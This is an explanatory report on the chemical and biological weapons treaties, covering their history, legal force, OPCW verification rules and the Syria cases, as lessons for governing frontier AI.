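# Lessons from chemical and biological weapons treaties for governing AI

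## What do the two treaties ban, and how binding are they?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each outlaw a whole class of weapons. The biological treaty covers weapons that spread disease-causing organisms or toxins (poisons from animals, plants or microbes, and synthetic copies of them). The chemical treaty covers weapons that harm people or animals through a chemical's toxicity. Nearly every country has joined both. The chemical treaty has a permanent agency with its own inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The biological treaty has no inspectors, and its members mostly depend on what other governments choose to report.

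Both treaties now come up often in discussions of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of these models. A model that helps a chemist or a programmer with ordinary work may also help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and governments would like to limit the harm without losing the benefit. Diplomats have faced a similar problem with chemicals and microbes for a century. For that reason, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes both treaties among the five security arrangements it examines for lessons about AI. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has drawn on them for rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Bruun cautions that autonomous weapons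 may not be inherently unlawful as a class, whereas chemical and biological weapons are. This caveat applies with more force to general-purpose models, because most of their uses are lawful.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

Modern chemical warfare began on 22 April 1915, when German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies in *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*. Ten years later the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, held a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The American delegate Theodore Burton proposed that countries stop exporting poison gas meant for war, and a Polish delegate asked that the same rule apply to germs.

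The conference's technical committee consulted chemists and bacteriologists, then reported that the materials of chemical warfare were "in everyday use in peace industries". It thought the proposed trade ban impracticable in most cases. Several delegates added that a ban would leave countries without a chemical industry exposed to countries that had one. The delegates gave up on controlling exports and prohibited the use of the weapons instead, as the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders recounts in *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015).

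The result was the Geneva Protocol, which delegates signed on 17 June 1925 and which came into force in 1928. It still has legal effect, and 146 states were parties in April 2025. It forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it left states free to develop, produce and stockpile both. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, notes that the parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which made the protocol a kind of contract. If one side in a war broke it, the other could respond with gas. It did not protect colonies, insurgent groups or states that had not joined. Many governments wrote these conditions into reservations when they ratified. The protocol also created no body to investigate violations. Most countries and legal scholars now regard its ban as customary international law, which binds even states that never signed.

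Governments resumed talks on both kinds of weapon in 1968, at a disarmament committee in Geneva, and finished the biological treaty within four years. The chemical treaty took another two decades, although the biological one obliged its members to keep negotiating towards it. Poli (2022), in *Chemical and Biological Weapons’ Disarmament*, attributes the difference largely to military value. Germs can spread beyond anyone's control, so armies saw little practical use for them. Chemical weapons seemed militarily useful, and governments would renounce them only if they could check that others had too. The use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88 added to the pressure for a treaty.

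The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, or the equipment to deliver them. They also may not transfer these to anyone or help anyone make them. Members had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy any existing weapons or convert them to peaceful uses, and they must prevent people on their territory from doing what the treaty bans. The core prohibition does not mention use, but lawyers derive a ban on use from the treaty's reaffirmation of the Geneva Protocol. A state can also hardly use a weapon lawfully if it may not possess it.

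The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, expressly bans the use of chemical weapons and also bans military preparations to use them. Members must destroy their production facilities as well as their weapons, including any they abandoned in another country. They must also pass criminal laws that apply to their own citizens abroad. Tear gas and similar agents were a hard case for the negotiators, who banned them as a method of warfare but let police use them for riot control. Poli notes the odd effect that a government may use these agents against civilians at home but not against enemy soldiers.

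Under both treaties, each state party (a country that has joined and is bound) promises never under any circumstances to do what the treaty bans, so an attack by someone else does not release it. The Geneva Protocol, by contrast, worked as a contract. Most parties to the protocol have since withdrawn the reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind, because that right would contradict the newer promise.

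The biological treaty has 189 states parties, according to the *Universalization toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, but UNODA's figure is probably more reliable because UNODA houses the treaty's support staff and names every country still outside it. The chemical treaty had 193 members in 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues.

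### Why the treaties ban purposes and not substances

The difficulty that surprised the delegates of 1925 is now called dual-use, meaning that the same item serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. Chlorine is the standard example. Water companies disinfect with it and manufacturers use it in bulk, so no government would accept a treaty that outlawed it. Yet it was the gas released at Ypres, and it has also killed people in this century.

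Both treaties deal with this through the general purpose criterion, which bans items according to their intended purpose, whether or not they appear on a list. Article II of the chemical treaty, on the OPCW's website, covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

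A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore legal, but under Article II the same cylinder becomes a chemical weapon if someone uses it to poison people. On 1 October 2016, a similar cylinder burst in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita and released a toxic irritant. The OPCW (2022) announced that its Fact-Finding Mission, which looks into reports of chemical attacks in Syria, had found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used the cylinder as a weapon.

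The criterion's reference to types and quantities gives outsiders something to test. A defence laboratory can plausibly say that it needs a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes. The biological treaty similarly prohibits agents and toxins if their type or amount cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose such as preventing disease or protecting people, which leaves room for vaccines and defensive research.

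A large advantage of drafting the ban this way is that it does not go out of date. A poison invented next year falls under it at once, without governments having to amend a list. The chemical treaty does have three lists, called schedules, but they determine which chemicals governments must report and inspectors must check. Chlorine is on none of them, as the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out, but using it to kill is still a violation.

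But purposes are hard to observe. Poli argues that anyone monitoring either treaty has to judge whether a state's intent is offensive or defensive, and often can't tell from the material itself. Someone who works out how a pathogen gets past a vaccine may be designing a better vaccine or a better weapon. Quantity is also a weaker clue to intent in biology than in chemistry, because a small stock of microbes can grow into a large one.

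### How binding each treaty is

International lawyers usually distinguish hard law, which legally binds states, from soft law, which consists of commitments, standards and guidelines that states or firms accept without being legally bound. If a state breaks a binding treaty, it owes reparation to those it injures, and they may respond with proportionate measures of their own. Ignoring a soft commitment, such as the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe, brings only political pressure.

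A plain division into binding and non-binding hides a good deal, however. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three scales in its place, on each of which a set of rules can stand high or low independently of the others:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which the rules bind legally.
- **Precision** is how clearly they define what a state must or must not do.
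- **Delegation** is how far states have given outside bodies the authority to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes.

The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. Abbott and colleagues call rules "hard" only if they rank high on at least obligation and delegation. A fully binding treaty can therefore count as soft, which can easily confuse readers because most lawyers don't use the word that way. Their scales describe the rules and don't measure compliance, so a state can violate a highly legalized treaty and keep a vague promise. Their table of examples includes neither of the weapons conventions, but both are easy to place.

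The two treaties are equally binding in law. UNODA states that a country that joins the biological treaty consents to be bound and must perform its obligations in good faith, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to describe that treaty as voluntary or as soft law in the ordinary sense. Both treaties also let a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues trace that clause to the 1963 test ban and treat it as a softening of obligation, but it softens both treaties equally.

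The mistake probably comes from the biological treaty's reporting system, which is not legally binding even though the treaty's ban is. Since 1986 its members have agreed to take part each year in confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or contacts meant to reduce suspicion without proving compliance. Lawyers commonly call these reports politically binding, which means that governments have promised to submit them but break no law if they do not. The reports differ from verification, which means gathering and judging evidence, by agreed procedures, of whether a state keeps its obligations. The chemical treaty makes verification a legal duty.

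The chemical treaty is more precise than the biological one. It has three annexes, on chemicals, on verification and on confidential information, and even its definitions include numerical thresholds. For instance, a plant with a capacity below one tonne does not count as a chemical weapons production facility. The biological treaty has no annexes or thresholds. It does not define the agents it covers or say how much of a pathogen is justified for a vaccine programme, and it leaves each government to decide how to write the ban into national law. Its central rule is still clear, and no government could argue that a bomb full of anthrax is lawful. But the treaty is vague about defensive research that begins to resemble research into attack.

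The treaties differ even more on delegation. The OPCW has a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat that carries out inspections. It does not rank at the top of the scale because it is not a court and its inspectors cannot punish anyone. Member states decide on penalties, and can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. The biological treaty has no comparable body; negotiations to create one failed in 2001. Its members can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. A small support unit in Geneva, set up in 2006, collects and circulates the annual reports but has no authority to judge them.

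The lack of precision and the lack of delegation make each other worse. Abbott and colleagues observe that vague rules can work well when a strong body interprets them, as American courts have done with antitrust law. Without one, the parties decide what the rules mean for their own conduct. The two weapons treaties use almost the same test of purpose, but they differ in who applies it. When a chemical plant holds more of a listed substance than its business seems to need, OPCW inspectors can ask why and check the answer against the plant's records. Under the biological treaty, each government judges its own laboratories, and a neighbour with doubts can ask for consultations but has no right to inspect them.

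## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention check compliance?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments report what their chemical plants make, and inspectors visit some of the plants to check the reports. A member that suspects another of cheating can also ask for an explanation or demand an inspection at short notice. Most of the detailed rules for these checks are in a long annex on verification. The treaty's three annexes have the same legal force as its articles, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* points out, so a government that turns away a routine inspection team breaks the treaty itself.

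### Who does the checking

Every member has a seat in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, which meets each year, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. The conference also elects the Executive Council, whose 41 members serve two-year terms and must represent the world's regions fairly. The Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors and had about 500 staff in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021).

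The secretariat deals with companies through governments. Each state party must set up a national authority, a government office that carries out the treaty at home. Britain's authority, in the energy ministry, collects figures from companies, sends declarations to The Hague and escorts inspectors around plants. The treaty binds states, not firms, so the authority needs national law to make companies comply. In Britain, companies can be prosecuted under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 for keeping poor records or denying inspectors enough access, according to the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

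The secretariat's largest early task was to watch states destroy their existing weapons. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which the World Federation of United Nations Associations wrote for a student conference. The United States destroyed the last of this declared stockpile in July 2023. Inspectors had a right to visit every storage and destruction site and monitor it with instruments, and the state that owned the weapons had to reimburse the OPCW for the cost.

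Some weapons remain outside that total. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items that its forces abandoned in China, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The 72,304 tonnes figure also depends on what governments chose to declare. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria's former government had omitted from its declarations.

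### Schedules and thresholds

With the declared stockpiles gone, most routine inspections take place at civilian plants. There are far too many plants to visit them all, so the treaty sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors (the ingredients for making them) that have a limited commercial market. One is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes and which one chemical step turns into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or precursors but that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

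The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of "discrete organic chemicals" (roughly, single identifiable carbon compounds). These chemicals are not on any of the treaty's schedules, and most are useless as weapons. The concern is the equipment, because a plant that makes pesticides might be able to switch to nerve agents. The rules are stricter for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, since the main nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of those elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

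Each class of chemicals has a yearly amount above which a government must declare a plant site, and usually a higher amount above which inspectors may visit it.

| Chemical | Declare above | Inspect above | Minimum notice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | almost all production | every declared facility | 24 hours | none |
| Schedule 2, part A, most toxic (marked with a star) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
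| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic, with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic, others | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

*Thresholds*, from India's National Authority CWC, describes the inspection threshold as generally ten times the declaration threshold. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 chemicals, but it is below seven for Schedule 3 chemicals, and the two thresholds are the same for ordinary organic chemicals. Governments report plants that fall between the two thresholds, but inspectors do not routinely visit them.

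The secretariat also gets some information about plants below every threshold, because each government must report national totals for every chemical in Schedules 2 and 3, with imports and exports broken down by partner country. In principle, the secretariat can then compare what one country says it exported with what another says it received.

### A plant that grows past the thresholds

Suppose a plant makes thiodiglycol, which is in part B of Schedule 2. It produces 0.8 tonnes in its first year, 4 tonnes in its second, 12 in its third and 0.5 in its fourth. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* sets out the rules that apply to it.

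In the first year the plant makes less than one tonne, so its government does not declare it. The company plans to make 4 tonnes in the second year, so the national authority must report the expected output at least 60 days before that year begins and the actual output within 90 days after it ends. If the company decides halfway through the year to make an extra batch, the authority must report it at least five days before work starts. Governments can meet these deadlines without much trouble, at least where the authority has staff. Britain submitted its 2024 figures on 18 March 2025, about two weeks early, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

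The declaration lists the plant's owner, address, particular building and capacity, and whether the equipment makes only the declared chemical or several. It also gives the amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and what the chemical is for. For domestic sales, the government must specify whether the buyer is another manufacturer, a trader or someone else, and for direct exports it must name the countries.

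At 4 tonnes, the plant is declared to the OPCW but is below the 10-tonne threshold for routine inspection. It passes that threshold in the third year, or slightly earlier, because a forecast above 10 tonnes is enough. Inspectors should then make an initial visit to assess the plant's risk, based on the toxicity of what it makes, how much it stores and how easily someone could convert it to produce weapons. This assessment affects how often they return. The OPCW and the government also normally sign a facility agreement, which sets the procedures for later visits.

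The plant stays open to inspection after its production falls to 0.5 tonnes in the fourth year. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to any of the previous three calendar years, so the 12 tonnes from year three count until the end of year six. A company therefore can't avoid inspection by cutting production for a year.

If the plant made phosgene instead, it would fall under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*, which covers Schedule 3, and the government would not have to declare it for making 12 tonnes. The government would have to declare the plant above 30 tonnes, and inspectors could come once the site's total passed 200 tonnes. Only production counts under this part, so it does not cover a factory that buys phosgene and uses it up, whereas processing or consuming a Schedule 2 chemical does count. The look-back period is one year, compared with three for Schedule 2. The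 government also reports output as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so inspectors learn much less than they would from an exact figure.

### What inspectors may see and sample

Inspectors give the government at least 48 hours' notice before they reach the thiodiglycol plant. A team usually has two to four members. Officials meet the team at the airport, check its written mandate and compare its equipment with an approved list. The officials must then get the team to the site within 12 hours. Inspectors often arrive knowing very little about how the plant works, so company staff brief them for up to three hours.

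Inspectors then tour the plant. They may look at where raw materials arrive, the pipes, valves and flow meters leading to the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment, and the places where staff handle waste. In Britain they typically also ask to see laboratories, warehouses, fire stations and first-aid rooms. The safety equipment and medicines on a site presumably offer clues to what its workers handle.

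The general rules in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II* let inspectors interview employees, though a government representative must be present and may object to irrelevant questions. Inspectors may also read the documents they consider relevant and have photographs taken. They may not run the equipment themselves, so they have to ask the staff to run any process they want to see in operation.

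Inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical, that the declared quantities are right, and that none of the declared chemical has gone to a forbidden use. They check the quantities with a mass balance, which compares how much of the chemical the plant had with where it went. Suppose a thiodiglycol plant began the year with 1 tonne in stock and made 12. It has to account for 13 tonnes. If its records show 8 tonnes sold, 3 turned into other products on site, 0.5 lost as waste and 1.5 still in the tanks, the figures add up. If invoices support only 5 tonnes of sales, 3 tonnes are missing and the company has to explain where they went. The inspectors use production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts, and they go back three years.

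This method depends heavily on the company's own paperwork. A firm that kept a consistent set of false books could probably pass, unless the buyers' records or the equipment revealed the deception. Chemical sampling is a more independent check. The site's staff take the samples while inspectors watch, and the government may keep duplicates. Inspectors normally analyse the samples on site with their own instruments. If they need to send samples elsewhere, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse them. In November 2024 there were 30 such laboratories in 25 countries for environmental samples and 18 in 14 countries for biomedical samples, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025).

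Sampling is less common than the treaty text suggests. Under Part VII, sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 plants, but the UK government tells companies that inspectors do it only occasionally. Sampling takes two extra inspectors and about 20 square metres of laboratory space.

Inspectors have weaker rights at Schedule 3 plants. They can see records only if they and the government agree that this would help, and they need the government's consent to send samples to an outside laboratory. They normally have 24 hours for the visit.

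Within a day of finishing an inspection, the team gives the government and the company its preliminary findings in writing. Small mistakes are common, such as a wrong address or an outdated owner's name, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. An undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure is more serious, and the government has to send a corrected declaration. The worst result is an "uncertainty", which inspectors record when they cannot complete the mass balance or have not seen enough to rule out Schedule 1 production. In these very rare cases, the Director-General asks the government for clarification and, if doubts remain, must inform the Executive Council without delay.

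### How companies keep their secrets

An inspector who can trace every pipe in a factory could learn trade secrets. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, which means negotiated limits on what inspectors may see. These limits should let them check compliance without learning unrelated secrets.

The fullest list of permitted measures is in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*. Negotiators wrote it for challenge inspections, but the same rules apply at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, and in some circumstances at Schedule 2 plants. A site may:

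- remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers;
- restrict sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the instruments do not reveal a secret recipe;
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random in place of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a particular area.

A government that limits inspectors' access must still show that it is complying. If it keeps a room closed during a challenge inspection, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the room is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The British guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions.

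Other rules protect confidential information. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, the agency may request only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident if it is unrelated to the treaty. Staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the agency. Some documents, such as plans of a plant, can stay locked up at the plant between visits. At the end of inspections in Britain, officials check that the team has erased its computer drives.

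These protections leave a gap for companies. If an OPCW employee leaks a trade secret, the Director-General can discipline that person and, in a serious case, lift their legal immunity. But under the annex, the organisation itself is not liable. A special commission hears confidentiality disputes between a member state and the OPCW, but the annex gives companies no standing before it.

### How much of the industry inspectors reach

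The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 (65%) at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. The products of this last group are the furthest from being weapons, but it seems reasonable to carry out many inspections there, because a state that wanted to hide production would be unwise to do it at a plant already listed under Schedule 1.

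For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, a computer picks the sites at random, giving weight to geographical balance and to what the secretariat knows about each site. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* limits the number of these inspections a country can receive in a year to three plus 5% of the sites it has declared in the two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections, and one with 1,000 can receive up to 20, or 2% of its sites. The cap protects countries with large industries from too many inspections, but it also means that a site in such a country may wait decades for one.

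Inspectors visit higher-risk plants more often. In Britain, they have returned to Schedule 1 sites every two to three years on average, and to Schedule 2 sites every three to four. No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or unscheduled site may receive more than two routine inspections a year.

The OPCW's budget is small by the standards of international security. It allocated 82.9 million euros for 2026, including 33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). Its members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March 2026, then Director-General Fernando Arias warned that the agency might miss the 2026 target because of travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that 32 members were behind on their dues in late 2025 and that the United States had halted funds for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

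### How the rules keep up with science

The general purpose criterion covers a new poison automatically, but the system of declarations and thresholds does not. Companies must report a chemical as a scheduled chemical only after governments add it to a schedule. Governments have been slow to do so, making the first change to the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook*, 2022).

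That change added the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed during the Cold War. The agents had been publicly known since the 1990s, but governments acted only after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. The conference adopted the amendment in November 2019, and it came into force the following June. Using a Novichok to hurt people was already illegal, but the amendment brought peaceful and defensive work with the listed agents under the declaration and inspection rules of Schedule 1.

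A more recent case shows that the treaty can ban a poison that its declarations and routine inspections don't cover. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, although Arias described it as more toxic than VX. He replied to the governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its source. The ban therefore applied in full, but no laboratory would have had to declare a small amount of epibatidine beforehand, and inspectors would have had no routine reason to look for it.

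The OPCW gets scientific advice from a Scientific Advisory Board of outside experts, who report to the Director-General. The board can only recommend changes. In April 2025 it proposed a workshop on the science behind possible changes to the schedules and declaration thresholds, in time for the treaty's next review conference. The Director-General can also set up temporary groups under the board to study subjects such as chemical forensics.

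One of these groups spent 2025 studying artificial intelligence. Its chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, told the board that language models can propose a route for making a chemical and that automated equipment can then carry it out, with no human involved at any step. If that becomes common, it could weaken a system in which inspectors look for large plants and for people who can explain the work done there. The group was also asked to look at benefits, including better detection and training. By March 2026 it had finished its report, but the board had not yet formally adopted it.

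### When one member suspects another

Routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared. For anything else, the treaty relies on its members to raise concerns under the procedures in *Article IX, Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*.

The mildest step is a request for clarification, a process that at no stage gives anyone the right to enter a building. A state can ask the other government directly, which must answer within 10 days, or send its question through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state can ask for more, and the council can have the Director-General appoint experts to study the evidence. A state that still has doubts 60 days after going to the council can request a special session of the full conference.

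Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any state party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The request must identify the site and include the information behind the suspicion. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and no national of either state may be on the team. The requesting state can ask to send an observer. The inspected state may refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

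The Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Three-quarters of all its members must vote to stop it. With 41 members that means 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members abstain or vote the other way. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, and the threshold does not fall if they sit on the council. This puts the burden on those who want to block an inspection, and an accused state would need unusually broad support to do so.

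The accused government has more scope to slow the inspectors once they arrive. If it objects to the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site, it can propose a wider one and negotiate. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing, but talks there can last another 72, so inspectors may wait up to 108 hours before they get inside. Counting the 12 hours' notice, the government could have five days to clean up. Access is much faster at sites a government has already declared, where the team should reach the boundary within 24 hours.

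The treaty limits what a government can do with the delay. The government must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's landing, and inspectors take over when they reach the boundary. They may also test air, soil and waste water from outside. But they have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could still remove documents or a small flask, though removing a production line would be much harder. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours, unless the government agrees to more.

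No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the British guide, which was updated in 2023 or later. The Director-General's March 2026 survey of the agency's work mentions none either, although it discusses allegations in several countries. The power has therefore very probably gone unused since 1997, though Britain and some other members have held practice inspections with the OPCW. Some officials and analysts have worried that challenge inspections will stop deterring anyone if no state ever requests one.

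Governments have understandable reasons not to request an inspection of another state. An accuser has to hand over evidence that may expose its intelligence sources. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the site had time to prepare, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. If the council finds that the request was abusive, it can also consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

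The secretariat cannot open a case itself to make up for this reluctance. During Sudan's civil war, governments have exchanged allegations of chemical weapons use and discussed them under Article IX. By March 2026 the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more. Arias told the council that in such situations the secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative".

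## What happened when states broke the chemical treaty or stopped paying for it?

For about fifteen years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member was known to have used chemical weapons, and members made most important decisions at the OPCW by consensus (Caves and Carus, 2022, *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*). Both ended with Syria, whose government joined the treaty under threat of attack, hid part of its arsenal and went on using poison gas in its civil war. The OPCW established much of what had happened, but it had no means of stopping the attacks.

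### Syria joins the treaty

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. They killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the treaty and give up its stockpile to avert them, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026). Russia, Assad's main ally, also pressed Syria to accept.

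Syria acceded to the chemical treaty on 14 September 2013. Two weeks later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to eliminate its chemical weapons programme. The resolution provided that if Syria did not comply, the council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. But any such measure needed a further vote, and Russia could veto it.

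The first stage went well. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and in 2014, during the war, ships carried them abroad for other states to destroy. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014, a team of OPCW specialists compared it with other evidence and raised 26 issues, of which Syria had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had not declared or that inspectors could not account for. For twelve years, the OPCW secretariat told members that it could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete.

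### Working out who was responsible

The attacks continued after the declared stockpile was gone. Many involved chlorine, which Syria could buy lawfully for civilian use. The OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 but gave it no mandate to name the attackers.

The Security Council filled that gap in 2015 by creating a joint UN–OPCW team. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the April 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks.

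Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria. In February 2017 Russia and China blocked sanctions over the chlorine attacks. That October and November, Russia vetoed three proposals to extend the joint team's mandate, and the team shut down. In April 2018, days after a chlorine attack on Douma, Russia vetoed a proposal for a new team.

Western governments then took the matter to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of its conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team, which investigates cases that the joint team had not reported on and in which the OPCW has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. The new team passes information to a UN body that helps prosecutors prepare cases.

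Getting around the veto this way made votes more common, and several governments saw attribution as a political task that a technical agency should not perform. In November 2025 the Chinese diplomat Wang Daxue complained that members increasingly called for a vote by default and that the tradition of consensus was suffering (China Daily, 2025). But consensus would have let Syria's allies block the investigations, so it is hard to see how members could have kept it and still named the attackers.

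The team's first report, in April 2020, found that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to:

- declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had;
- resolve the open questions about its original declaration.

Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office in the OPCW. It was the first time members had punished a state in this way.

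Syria's suspension came four years after the Ltamenah attacks, and the penalty was light. Syria lost its vote in meetings but kept any weapons it was hiding. Harsher punishment came from outside the treaty. The United States carried out air strikes after the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma, the second time with Britain and France. The Security Council did not authorise the strikes in either case.

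### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, met the new authorities in Damascus and called the visit a "reset" after eleven years of obstruction, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Treaty obligations bind a state whoever governs it, so the new government inherited Assad's unfinished declaration. It also agreed to let inspectors see much more than Assad had allowed.

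OPCW teams started visiting sites in Syria in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the weapons programme. Samples from corroded barrels buried at one site contained a chemical warfare agent. At a site in the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the secretariat had learned of them but before inspectors could reach them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

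Wars in the region made the search harder. After Assad's fall, Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from radicals. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that the strikes had complicated the search for what remained. OPCW staff also had to leave Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the American and Israeli war with Iran, and could not resume their visits until the region was calmer.

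The most important discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal region and central Syria. In June the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria's representative said his government had by then facilitated 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages.

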